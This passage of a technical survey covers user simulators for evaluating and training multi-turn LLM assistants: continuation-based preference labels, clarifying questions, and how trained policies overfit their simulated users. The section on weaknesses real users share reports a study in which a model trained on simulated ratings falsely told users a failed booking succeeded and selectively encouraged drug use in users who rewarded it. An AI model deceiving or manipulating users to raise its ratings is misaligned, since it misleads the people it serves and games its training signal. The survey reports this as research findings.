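which is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(D)$ only when $\rho$ is above 0.5. With a weaker correlation, the evaluator would do better to ignore the simulator and average the human differences. A refinement gives the simulated differences less weight when they predict poorly. With plenty of simulated scenarios and the best weight, the variance is $1-\rho^2$ times what the human sample alone would give. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the human comparisons, and a correlation of 0.2 saves 4%.

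The evidence on individual judgements suggests that the saving will often be small. In PRISM-X, simulated users barely predicted which assistant a given person would prefer. Takanobu and colleagues report more promising correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, but these are for success with one system at a time. Some of that agreement probably arises because certain bookings are hard with any system, and that part cancels when the evaluator subtracts one system's result from another's.

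The required sample size also depends on whether each person tries both policies. If so, $D_j$ is a difference within one person. If two randomly assigned people use one policy each, $D_j$ also includes the difference between them, which no simulator can predict. That difference can be large. When two SimulatorArena participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the interaction differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases.

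The correction also moves the estimate towards the preferences of the people who took part. If they were paid volunteers acting out a booking, the estimate applies to paid volunteers, and real customers may prefer the other policy. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies the related problem of getting estimates that hold beyond the original sample when language models imitate human raters imperfectly.

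A developer with many pairs of policies to compare might run several simulators and send people only the pairs on which the simulators disagree. *Wrong Together* tested this idea on its survey data. Among the between-country comparisons that had a clear verdict, 63.7% were off by more than ten percentage points. Setting aside the fifth of comparisons on which the six language models disagreed most reduced this only to 54.8%, because the models often made the same mistake.

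## Labelling preferences with simulated continuations

Knowing which of two policies is better helps a developer decide which to release, but training a better one requires judgments of individual replies. With a simulated user, the developer can base those judgments on how the conversation continues after each reply instead of on a rater's guess.

The developer takes one prefix and has the policy write two candidate replies. From each reply, the conversation continues several times, with the simulated user writing the user's turns and a policy writing the assistant's. A program or judge model scores the finished conversations, and the reply with the higher average becomes the preferred one in a training pair. If $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_K$ are continuations that start with prefix $s$ and reply $a$, and policy $\pi$ writes the later replies, the average is

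$$\hat Q_\pi(s,a)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R(\tau_k).$$

This estimates $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected outcome of the whole conversation after that reply, for users who behave like the simulator. If each continuation runs for $w$ exchanges of one user turn and one assistant turn, labelling a pair of replies takes $2+4Kw$ generated turns and $2K$ scores. With three continuations per reply and two exchanges per continuation, that is 26 generated turns, compared with 2 for judging the replies alone.

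In the flight example, suppose the simulated customer means the Tuesday flight. The two candidate replies are A's question about which booking to move and B's report that it has moved the Friday flight. Three continuations of each reply might go as follows.

| Continuation | After A's question | After B's guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer names Tuesday, A moves it: 1 | Customer objects, B corrects it: 1 |
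| 2 | Customer names Tuesday, A moves it: 1 | Customer says thanks and leaves: 0 |
| 3 | Customer leaves without answering: 0 | Customer says thanks and leaves: 0 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A rater who saw only the two replies, and did not know which flight the customer meant, would probably prefer B's because it reports a finished job, but the continuations favour A's. Three continuations per reply is a small sample, but it is often enough to show a difference this large. With the earlier figures, A succeeds with 90% of such customers and B with 50%, so A's reply gets the higher average 76% of the time, B's does 4% of the time, and they tie 19% of the time.

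The assistant, however, cannot tell a Tuesday customer from the 80% who mean Friday. With the Friday customers, B always succeeds, while A loses one in ten. Over all customers, both replies succeed 90% of the time. But if the developer draws one customer per prefix and records only which reply won, B wins about 23% of the pairs and A about 15%, with the rest tied. A reward model trained on those labels would learn to score guessing higher. The developer can prevent this by averaging over customers before choosing a winner, or by recording how much better one reply did.

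### Clarifying questions

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024), an early example of the method, averages scores over simulated users. It uses short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, for which several annotators had given different answers. Each answer defines one simulated user. When the model asks a clarifying question, every simulated user replies in line with the answer they want, and a second model then answers each of them. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. A direct answer is scored the same way and is preferred in a tie, which discourages needless questions.

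The researchers then applied direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The table shows F1 scores, which measure how well the model's answers match the set of answers users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, learned from examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
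| The same, then trained on an ordinary reward model's preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, then trained on outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The last two rows differ only in how the researchers ranked the same candidate questions, so the gain of 4 to 6 points comes from considering the outcome when ranking. Some of the benefit of asking at all may be artificial. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with a single correct answer, where there was nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help in general, but the simulated user knows the answer and a real person asking the question usually doesn't. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but subtler hints could have got through.

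Learning when to ask a question was harder. A version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for asking equally often at random.

A 2026 successor values a question without branching. In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a frozen copy of the model measures how much the simulated user's reply $u$ raises the probability of the correct answer $y^*$:

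$$\text{gain}=\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid s,a,u)-\log P_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid s,a).$$

For example, a user asks for a figure from a financial table that covers both 2018 and 2019. A question that gets the user to name the year produces a large gain, while a vague one produces almost none. A separate bonus rewards asking about ambiguous requests, and a penalty discourages asking about clear ones. The trained model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Li and colleagues also prompted a model to choose without training it, and it asked about 32.9% of ambiguous requests and 41.0% of clear ones. The method needs a known correct answer and a label for each request as ambiguous or clear, so it suits question-answering datasets better than open-ended work.

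### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied continuations to longer tasks: writing documents, writing code and solving mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini played a user with a hidden goal, and the score of a conversation was

$$R(\tau)=S(\tau)-\min(\lambda n,1)+J(\tau).$$

Here $S$ measures success at the task, $n$ is the number of tokens in the conversation, and $J$ is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement. For code and mathematics, $\lambda$ was 0.0005, so 2,000 tokens subtract a full point, as much as a correct solution adds. The researchers sampled three continuations of up to two exchanges for each reply.

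In one case, the preferred reply depends on how far the conversation is simulated. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code at once, but the code also removes common words, which the user did not ask for. The other reply asks about the user's requirements. A judge of helpfulness preferred the first. On task success alone, both replies scored zero, because the first had the wrong code and the second had none. With two or three simulated exchanges, the second reply scored much higher, because the assistant went on to write code that passed every test.

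The table compares Llama 3.1 8B, the same model prompted to ask questions, and a CollabLLM version that kept simulating continuations during training. A judge model scored interactivity out of 100.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passes the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
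| Interactivity, documents | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Interactivity, code | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Interactivity, mathematics | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

Interactivity, which training had rewarded directly, rose far more than task success. Versions trained on immediate rewards did worse on document writing than those trained on simulated continuations.

Wu and colleagues also ran a study in which 201 paid participants each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, assigned at random. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% for the original model. With about 60 people per assistant, that difference is roughly two standard errors. CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% faster, although some complained that it asked for information they had already given. This is better evidence than most work on simulated users provides, because real people preferred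 the result. But no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, so we can't tell from the study how much of the benefit came from the continuations rather than from additional training of any kind.

### Learning from the size of the difference

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced REFUEL, which keeps the size of the difference between two replies. In each round of training, the ideal new policy shifts probability towards replies with a high $Q$ without moving too far from the current policy $\pi_t$:

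$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}.$$

The constant $\eta$ controls the size of the step, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

$$Q(s,a)=\frac1\eta\Big[\ln Z(s)+\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}\Big].$$

$Z(s)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a given prefix. Subtracting the equation for a second reply $a'$ therefore removes it. The difference in score between one continuation of $a$ and one of $a'$ is an unbiased estimate of $Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$, so REFUEL trains the new policy $\pi$ to minimise the average of

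$$\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_t(a'\mid s)}\Big]-\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big]\Big)^2.$$

One continuation per reply is enough because a least-squares fit estimates the average, so the noise evens out over many prefixes. In the flight example, A's lead over B is $0.9-0.5=0.4$ with the 20% of customers who mean Tuesday and $0.9-1=-0.1$ with the rest. The average is $0.2\times0.4-0.8\times0.1=0$, so REFUEL would correctly learn no preference, whereas counting wins would favour B.

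REFUEL also takes its prefixes from the current policy's conversations with the simulated user. Gao and colleagues tested the two ideas separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original at each turn.

| Source of prefixes | What the score covers | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
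|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Last reply only | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Log | Rest of the conversation | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% |
| Own conversations | Last reply only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
| Own conversations | Rest of the conversation (REFUEL) | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% |

By turn 5, either change alone helps considerably. The gap between 57.8% and 58.6% is well within chance for 500 test conversations, so it is unclear whether scoring the rest of the conversation still adds anything at turn 5 when the prefixes already come from the policy's own conversations. Training and testing also used the same simulated user. In a separate experiment that used logged user turns for both, REFUEL still beat the version trained on last replies, by 79.6% to 73.4% on one dataset and 82.8% to 80.2% on another.

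### Comparing whole conversations

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated teacher trained on preferences between complete conversations. One baseline used continuation labels, for which a judge model compared two replies after each conversation had run to its end. The teacher trained on these labels did no better than one trained on labels from a judge that only predicted each reply's effect, winning 48.5% of comparisons between them. Under the same training method, the teacher trained on whole-conversation preferences beat the one trained on continuation labels 59.2% of the time.

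The difference lies in what a good reply has to beat. Leaving aside a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point, Shani and colleagues define the value of a reply as

$$Q(s,a)=\Pr(\tau\succ\tau'\mid s,a),$$

where $\tau$ continues from $s$ and $a$, and $\tau'$ is a fresh conversation from the opening. If a teacher has already bored the student, two replies from that point can differ in how well they recover, but both may lose to a conversation that never became boring. Labels from a shared prefix compare only the two recoveries.

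The researchers also point out that continuation labels go out of date as the policy changes. REFUEL partly avoids this by generating new continuations in every round, so the researchers' baseline is not the strongest version of the method. Their experiment used small models with a simulated student and no human judges. Their results are a reason to test whole-conversation preferences as an alternative, but not to abandon branching, which identifies the reply responsible for a difference much more directly.

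### What a label inherits

A continuation label depends on the simulated user, the judge and the policy that writes the later replies. CollabLLM's simulated user has instructions to start with vague requests and save effort, so a clarifying question is likely to help. It may end the chat when it has reached its goal or decides that the assistant can't help, but it has no instruction to leave because a question annoyed it. If the flight customers were simulated this way, $q$, the share who give up when asked, would be 0, and A would beat B by 1.0 to 0.9. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) adds that methods like CollabLLM assume users have a complete but hidden intention. Labels from these methods therefore don't reward helping someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

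A simulator can also undervalue good questions. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user answers only questions that match a reference question in meaning and calls the rest irrelevant. A useful question that the dataset's annotators didn't think of would get no credit.

These errors can outweigh the benefit of looking ahead. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared training on simulated conversations with training on single replies to real prefixes, using the same judges and scoring rules. The assistant trained with the best role-playing simulator did worse than the one trained on single replies. Only training with a simulator fine-tuned on human messages consistently matched or beat single-reply training. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues,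 2026) found that training on simulated conversations worked better than training on fixed logs, and that fine-tuning the simulator on human conversations improved results further. It scored the final answer against a known correct one, which may explain why the results differ, since an easily pleased simulated user cannot raise the score of a wrong answer.

The judge's standards matter most when no such answer exists. The instructions for CollabLLM's interactivity judge give the top score only to an assistant that asks all relevant questions, so a model can score well by asking more. When Wu and colleagues tested the coding version of CollabLLM on questions about a text, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model. But it also failed to answer 27.7% of clear questions directly, up from 9.6%. *RLHS* (2025) simulates what happens after the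 user acts on the assistant's advice, such as whether a product they bought meets their needs. The human or model evaluator sees this outcome before giving feedback, which is meant to make the judgment better informed.

The policy that continues the conversation matters because a question helps only if the assistant uses the answer well. If A misread the customer's answer 30% of the time and never recovered, asking would succeed with 63% of customers instead of 90%, and guessing would be better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, merging the asking and answering models into one lowered Llama 2's score from 32.8 to 28.7. CollabLLM's initial training data came from conversations in which GPT-4o was the assistant, so its labels favoured replies that GPT-4o could follow up well but an 8-billion-parameter model might not. Generating continuations with the model being trained removes that mismatch,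 but the labels must then be updated regularly.

### How far to continue

Longer continuations capture more of a reply's effects but rely more heavily on the simulator. Wang and colleagues derive a limit on the resulting error. Let $\delta_i$ measure how far the probabilities of the simulated user's next message are from a real user's at turn $i$, and let no turn earn a reward larger than $R_{\max}$ in size. Over $H$ turns,

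$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i.$$

An early error has a larger weight because it affects every later turn. If $\delta$ is the same at each turn, the sum is $3\delta$ for two turns, $15\delta$ for five and $55\delta$ for ten. This quadratic growth is a worst case and requires every turn to earn a reward. For a conversation with a single score at the end, as in the flight example, the same reasoning gives a limit of $R_{\max}\sum_i\delta_i$, which grows linearly with the number of turns. Errors that affect both candidate replies equally also cancel when the developer compares the replies.

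How long a continuation has to be depends on the task. The value of A's question becomes clear after one further exchange, while the effect of an early decision about an article's structure may appear much later. In CollabLLM's document task, going from one exchange to three generally improved results, but Wu and colleagues chose two to save computation. More turns do not always reveal a mistake, because a customer who has not noticed the wrong booking will thank the assistant and end the conversation.

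### Simulators that rate each reply

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) trained simulated users to rate every reply they receive. Before writing its next message, the simulator privately notes what it thinks of the reply, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a rating from 1 to 5. The user messages in the training data came from WildChat, and Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the ratings from the conversations, including how the user responded.

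The researchers tested the ratings on SimulatorArena's conversations, which the participants had scored. They averaged each simulator's ratings over each conversation and measured the rank correlation between these averages and the participants' scores.

| Simulator size (parameters) | Prompted to rate | Trained to rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

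Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the improvement for the largest could be due to chance. Even the best correlation leaves most of the variation in people's scores unexplained, so a single rating is a poor guide to how satisfied a particular person was.

Naous and colleagues then used the ratings as rewards for a small assistant and measured how many items on task-specific checklists its answers satisfied. The score rose from 28.8% before training to 41.4% with the simulator's own ratings, and to 41.1% with the same simulator and a separate judge model. The difference between the two methods is well within the variation between test runs, but training without the judge took less than half the computation. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the original ratings and also graded the final test, so the assistant may have scored well partly by learning that model's preferences.

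Unlike an ordinary reward model, such a simulator provides a judgement from the user's side of the conversation and a likely next message. *MIMESIS* uses this information in more detail, turning its simulator's thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The notes guide the assistant's training, but the assistant does not see them while it converses.

A turn-by-turn rating still reflects how the reply looks to the user at that moment, so maximising the average rating is not the same as maximising $Q$. A simulated customer who believes B has moved the right flight might rate B's message 5 and A's question 3. Training on these ratings alone would teach the assistant to guess confidently, and a simulator that more faithfully reproduced customers who don't check would strengthen this effect.

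## How a trained policy overfits its simulated user

Testing a policy with a flawed simulator gives a wrong score. Training with that simulator also changes the policy, in whatever direction raises the score, including directions that only exploit the flaw. As before, policy $\pi$ scores $\hat V(\pi)=V(\pi)+b+d(\pi)$ with simulated users, where $d$ is the policy-specific bias. If training turns $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$, the simulated gain is

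$$\hat V(\pi_1)-\hat V(\pi_0)=\underbrace{V(\pi_1)-V(\pi_0)}_{\text{change with real users}}+\underbrace{d(\pi_1)-d(\pi_0)}_{\text{change in simulator error}}.$$

A policy can raise its training signal by serving people better or by picking up habits that work only on this simulator, such as waiting for facts that the simulated user volunteers or phrasing questions to get the fullest answer from one particular model. The second kind of gain is simulator overfitting. The training signal contains only the sum of the two gains, so they can't be separated from that signal alone.

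Take the simulated flight customer that always objects to a wrong booking ($c=1$). Asking scores 90%, as before, while guessing scores 100% however often the guess is right. Training therefore favours guessing and gives no reason to guess well. A policy that simply moves the first booking on the list might be right half the time. Compared with asking, it would raise the simulated score from 90% to 100%. But only half of real customers notice a mistake, so real success would fall from 90% to 75%. (A small penalty for each turn would help a little, because corrections take extra turns.)

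The harm from overfitting may take a while to appear. Early in training, many of the changes that raise the simulated score also help real users. Once the policy has made most of those changes, the remaining ways to raise the score are more likely to work only on the simulator. Success with real users can then decline while the simulated score keeps rising.

### Picking the best of many policies

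A milder form of this happens without any training. Suppose a developer has 20 finished policies whose real success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the simulator's policy-specific errors have the same standard deviation and are unrelated to quality. The simulated scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+3^2}\approx4.2$ points. If the success rates and errors are normally distributed, the best of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations, or 7.9 points, above the mean.

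Only part of that lead is real. With $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_d$ for the two standard deviations, and $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ for the average real and simulated scores,

$$\mathbb E\big[V-\mu\mid\hat V\big]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_d^2}\,(\hat V-\hat\mu).$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is really about 4 points better than average. The other 4 points arise because the developer picked a policy that the simulator happens to overrate. Running more simulated conversations does not help, because $d$ is a systematic error and does not average out.

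Still, the developer in this example ends up with a better policy than one picked at random. Selection can only exploit errors already present among the 20 candidates, while training keeps producing new candidates and moves towards those with larger errors.

### Policies that fail with an unfamiliar user

In the classic demonstration, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained restaurant-search policies with two simulated users. One followed an agenda and handwritten rules. The other was a small neural network that had learned to write user messages from 1,609 recorded dialogues. They trained five policies on each simulator, from different random starting points, for 4,000 dialogues, and then tested every policy on both simulators. The table shows average success rates.

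| Trained on | Tested on rule-based user | Tested on learned user |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Learned user | 94.0% | 96.6% |

Policies trained on the rule-based simulator were close to perfect with it but failed more than half the time with the learned simulator. An evaluator with only the rule-based simulator would have picked these policies. Part of the drop may come from how the simulators communicate. The rule-based simulator passed its meaning directly to the system, while the learned simulator wrote sentences that a simple parser had to interpret, so policies trained on the rule-based simulator had never had to recover from a misread sentence.

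The policies trained on the learned user overfitted too, though much less. As training increased from 1,000 to 4,000 dialogues, their average success with that user rose from 95.4% to 96.6%, but their average success with the rule-based user fell from 97.3% to 94.0%, and it fell in all five training runs.

Kreyssig and colleagues then paid workers to hold 250 dialogues with each of four policies. From the policies trained with each simulator, they chose the one that had scored best with the rule-based user and the one that had scored best with the learned user.

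| Trained on | Chosen for its score on | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Learned user | Rule-based user | 93.4% |
| Learned user | Learned user | 91.8% |
| Rule-based user | Learned user | 90.0% |
| Rule-based user | Rule-based user | 88.5% |

In both pairs, the policy chosen on the simulator it had not trained with did better, as the selection argument predicts, but gaps of 1.6 and 1.5 points are well within chance for samples of this size. The policy that scored 93.4% had also trained for 1,000 dialogues and the one that scored 91.8% for 4,000, so the simulator used to choose them was not the only difference. The advantage of training on the learned user is about 3 points when the pairs are pooled, or 1.8 standard errors.

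The policy that succeeded with 90.0% of people had succeeded only 71.5% of the time with the learned user, an unfamiliar simulator. The human test was easier in that every goal was achievable. Even so, a poor score with a new simulator is better evidence of overfitting than of how badly a policy will do with people.

### Realistic wording and unusual requests

*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to six simulators, again for restaurant search. Three chose the user's next act by handwritten rules, and three learned to choose it from recorded dialogues. In each group, one simulator worded its messages with fixed templates, one with sentences retrieved from real dialogues, and one with text from a neural network. The researchers trained one policy on each simulator, ran every policy with all six, and had 100 paid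 workers try each policy. In the last column, a partly solved problem counts as half.

| Training simulator | Success with it | Average over all six | Solved with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, templates | 97.5% | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated text | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.4% |
| Learned, templates | 99.0% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 57.3% | 82.3% |
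| Learned, generated text | 77.0% | 46.1% | 60.7% |

Success with the training simulator is a poor guide to the results with people in the last column. It ranks only 6 of the 15 pairs of policies in the same order as those results, while average success over all six simulators ranks 13 in the same order. Some of the differences between policies in the results with people are small enough to be chance, but this is still a good reason to test on several simulators.

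A policy can overfit severely to the wording of its simulated user alone. The policy trained with a simulator that chose the user's acts by rules and worded them with templates succeeded in 97.5% of dialogues with that simulator. Its success fell to 54.0% when the same rules chose the acts but the sentences were retrieved from real dialogues. The policy trained on the retrieved sentences succeeded in 96.0% of dialogues with the template simulator, and it also did better with people than the template-trained policy.

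The lower half of the table shows that a simulator trained on real users does not necessarily produce a better policy. Volunteers who read simulated dialogues gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall rating of the six simulators, yet the policy trained on it solved only 78.1% of people's problems. Shi and colleagues found that the learned simulators kept to the most common paths through a conversation. For example, they seldom asked whether anything else was available, so the policies trained on them got little practice at answering that question.

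### Changing only the training simulator

The best evidence on present-day assistants comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026). Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, varying only the simulated user. They used the same training method and scoring rules throughout, and the same two judge models scored every conversation. All the simulators were versions of one 14-billion-parameter model, and each received a summary of what a real WildChat user had wanted.

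The simplest simulator was a role-player that used CollabLLM's instructions for acting as a user and wrote every message itself. A second version started with a real user's opening message, and a third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user. The last simulator also started with real opening messages, but the researchers had fine-tuned it on messages from WildChat users.

In the human study, 283 people each worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing for at least five turns. At every turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

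| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on fine-tuned user vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained on fine-tuned user vs trained on role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training on the role-player, the most common kind of simulator, therefore had no detectable benefit. Participants often found the resulting assistant thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user as more personal and natural, though they preferred the alternative when they wanted something short.

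The design gave both assistants the same prefix at each turn, with a live person writing the user's side. The replies can therefore be compared directly, but neither assistant conducted a whole conversation on its own, so the win rates do not measure where each would have led its users.

They also don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the role-player in this study generated its own opening messages, whereas the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones. An automatic test helps separate the effects of these two differences. The assistants wrote the final reply in 1,024 real conversations from the WildBench benchmark, and three other judge models checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements.

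| Training simulator | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Role-player | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned user with real openings | 61.5% |

Real openings account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-player and the fine-tuned user. Fine-tuning still adds 3.8 points over the best role-player. WildBench may slightly overstate the benefit of fine-tuning because the benchmark and the training data both come from WildChat, although the researchers used separate conversations for training. The fine-tuned user's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, role play and editing, at 10 to 13 points. There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding.

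### Testing assistants on each other's simulators

Suh and colleagues also ran every assistant with every simulator. They added a simulator that no assistant had trained with, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, most of which were with newer models. The scores are ratings out of 100 from the judges used in training.

| Tested with | Untrained | Role-player | With openings | With personas | Fine-tuned |
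|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| With openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| New fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The columns show which simulator each assistant trained with. When the plain role-player is the user, the assistant trained with it scores 88.5, almost the same as the 88.7 for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. With the new fine-tuned user, the role-player-trained assistant scores nearly 10 points lower than the other. This gap would not have appeared in earlier studies that trained and tested on the same role-player.

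In the same table, the assistant trained on the plain role-player beat the untrained one with all five simulators, by 12 to 20 points, but people had no preference between them. This is a reason to worry about relying on such tests. The human study covered only writing, which may explain some of the discrepancy. It is also likely that using the same two judge models for the training rewards and the test scores contributed. An assistant that has learned to produce responses that those models rate highly will score well whichever simulator plays the user.

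The damage grew as conversations went on. The researchers compared the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user with the one trained on the role-player with real openings. When the role-player was the user, the gap between their scores stayed roughly constant from turn to turn. With the fine-tuned user, both assistants' scores fell in longer conversations, and the assistant trained on the role-player fell faster. Its training had included few such awkward follow-ups, and a weak reply leads to an even less familiar situation. People's preference for the assistant trained on the fine-tuned user also tended to strengthen over the conversation, though the results for single turns are imprecise.

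Using a bigger model helped only the fine-tuned simulator. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the WildBench requirements. Those trained with role-players that had real openings and personas met 57.7% with the original 14-billion-parameter model, and 57.5% and 59.2% with newer models of 14 and 32 billion, with no statistically significant gain. A more capable model probably writes more fluent messages without behaving any more like the people it is playing.

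These results all come from small English-language assistants, with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters. A larger assistant might gain less from practice with awkward users because it already handles them, or it might be better at finding a simulator's weaknesses. The researchers trained only one assistant for each condition, so the intervals above reflect the choice of participants but not the variation between training runs, which can be considerable. Kreyssig and colleagues trained five policies identically on the rule-based user, and their success with the learned user averaged 45.5%, while the best reached 71.5%.

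### A predictable simulator

Judges cannot explain overfitting when the reward comes from a database. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (March 2026) trained assistants on customer-service tasks that use a database check like τ-bench's. In one experiment, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in two separate runs, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the user. The simulator's temperature was 0.1 in one run, which made its messages highly predictable, and 1.0 in the other.

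The assistant trained with the predictable, low-temperature user earned higher rewards and learned faster. A predictable user may just be easier to serve, so this alone does not prove overfitting. The researchers also tested both assistants on τ²-bench at intervals during training. The low-temperature user's assistant kept its scores to the end when DeepSeek-V3.2 still played the user, but with GPT-4.1 as the user, its score on the shop tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The assistant trained with the higher-temperature user stayed level or kept improving with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other.

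One would expect this rise and fall if a policy first learns the task and then learns its simulator's quirks. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the assistant found phrasings that got extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they do not identify any. They also did not test the assistants with people, so the evidence for worse performance is a worse score with another simulator. A developer watching only the training score would have kept the final version of the low-temperature assistant, while a test with GPT-4.1 would have favoured a version from several hundred steps earlier.

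### Weaknesses that real users share

A policy can also exploit a weakness that the simulator shares with people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket, and its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

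In another task, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and give them that encouragement, while treating the others properly. Using a judge model to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

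Testing with a different simulated user might not expose the false booking. Any user who cannot see the failed tool call might thank the assistant, including a real customer, who might not learn of the failure until the day of the flight. The higher rating would carry over to new users. The fault lies in rewarding the rating instead of the booking. A database check like the one in *LOGIGEN* would score the conversation as a failure.

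### Reducing overfitting

The simplest safeguard is to keep at least one simulator out of training and test the policy on it regularly. This simulator should differ from the training one in wording, underlying model or range of requests, since policies in the experiments above broke down when these changed. A developer who uses the held-out simulator to choose among hundreds of saved versions will gradually select for policies that exploit its errors too, so the final test needs another simulator or, better, people.

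Training can also use a more varied simulated user. The *LOGIGEN* result supports a higher temperature, but it comes from a single pair of settings, and too much randomness will make a simulated user incoherent. The evidence for personas is weaker. Adding them to the role-player with real openings raised the assistant's scores by about 2 points with each of the two fine-tuned users, but on WildBench the assistants trained with and without personas were nearly tied, with the persona version winning 51.0% of comparisons. A model asked to be impatient may produce a stereotype that other models readily recognise but that real users resemble less closely.

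Fine-tuning the simulator on human messages has the strongest support, because the study by Suh and colleagues tested the assistant trained with it on people. Older results from restaurant search suggest checking what such a simulator leaves out. If 3% of customers ask about refunds and the simulator almost never does, the developer could add refund scenarios. A fine-tuned simulator can also become less reliable as training makes the policy less like the assistants in the simulator's data.

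Suh and colleagues propose two ways to address this but tested neither. One is to start from real prefixes at various points in a conversation and simulate only a few turns from each, so errors have fewer turns to build up. They already do a limited version of this by starting from real opening messages. But short continuations miss later consequences, and prefixes from policy A's log would contain no reactions to a wrong booking.

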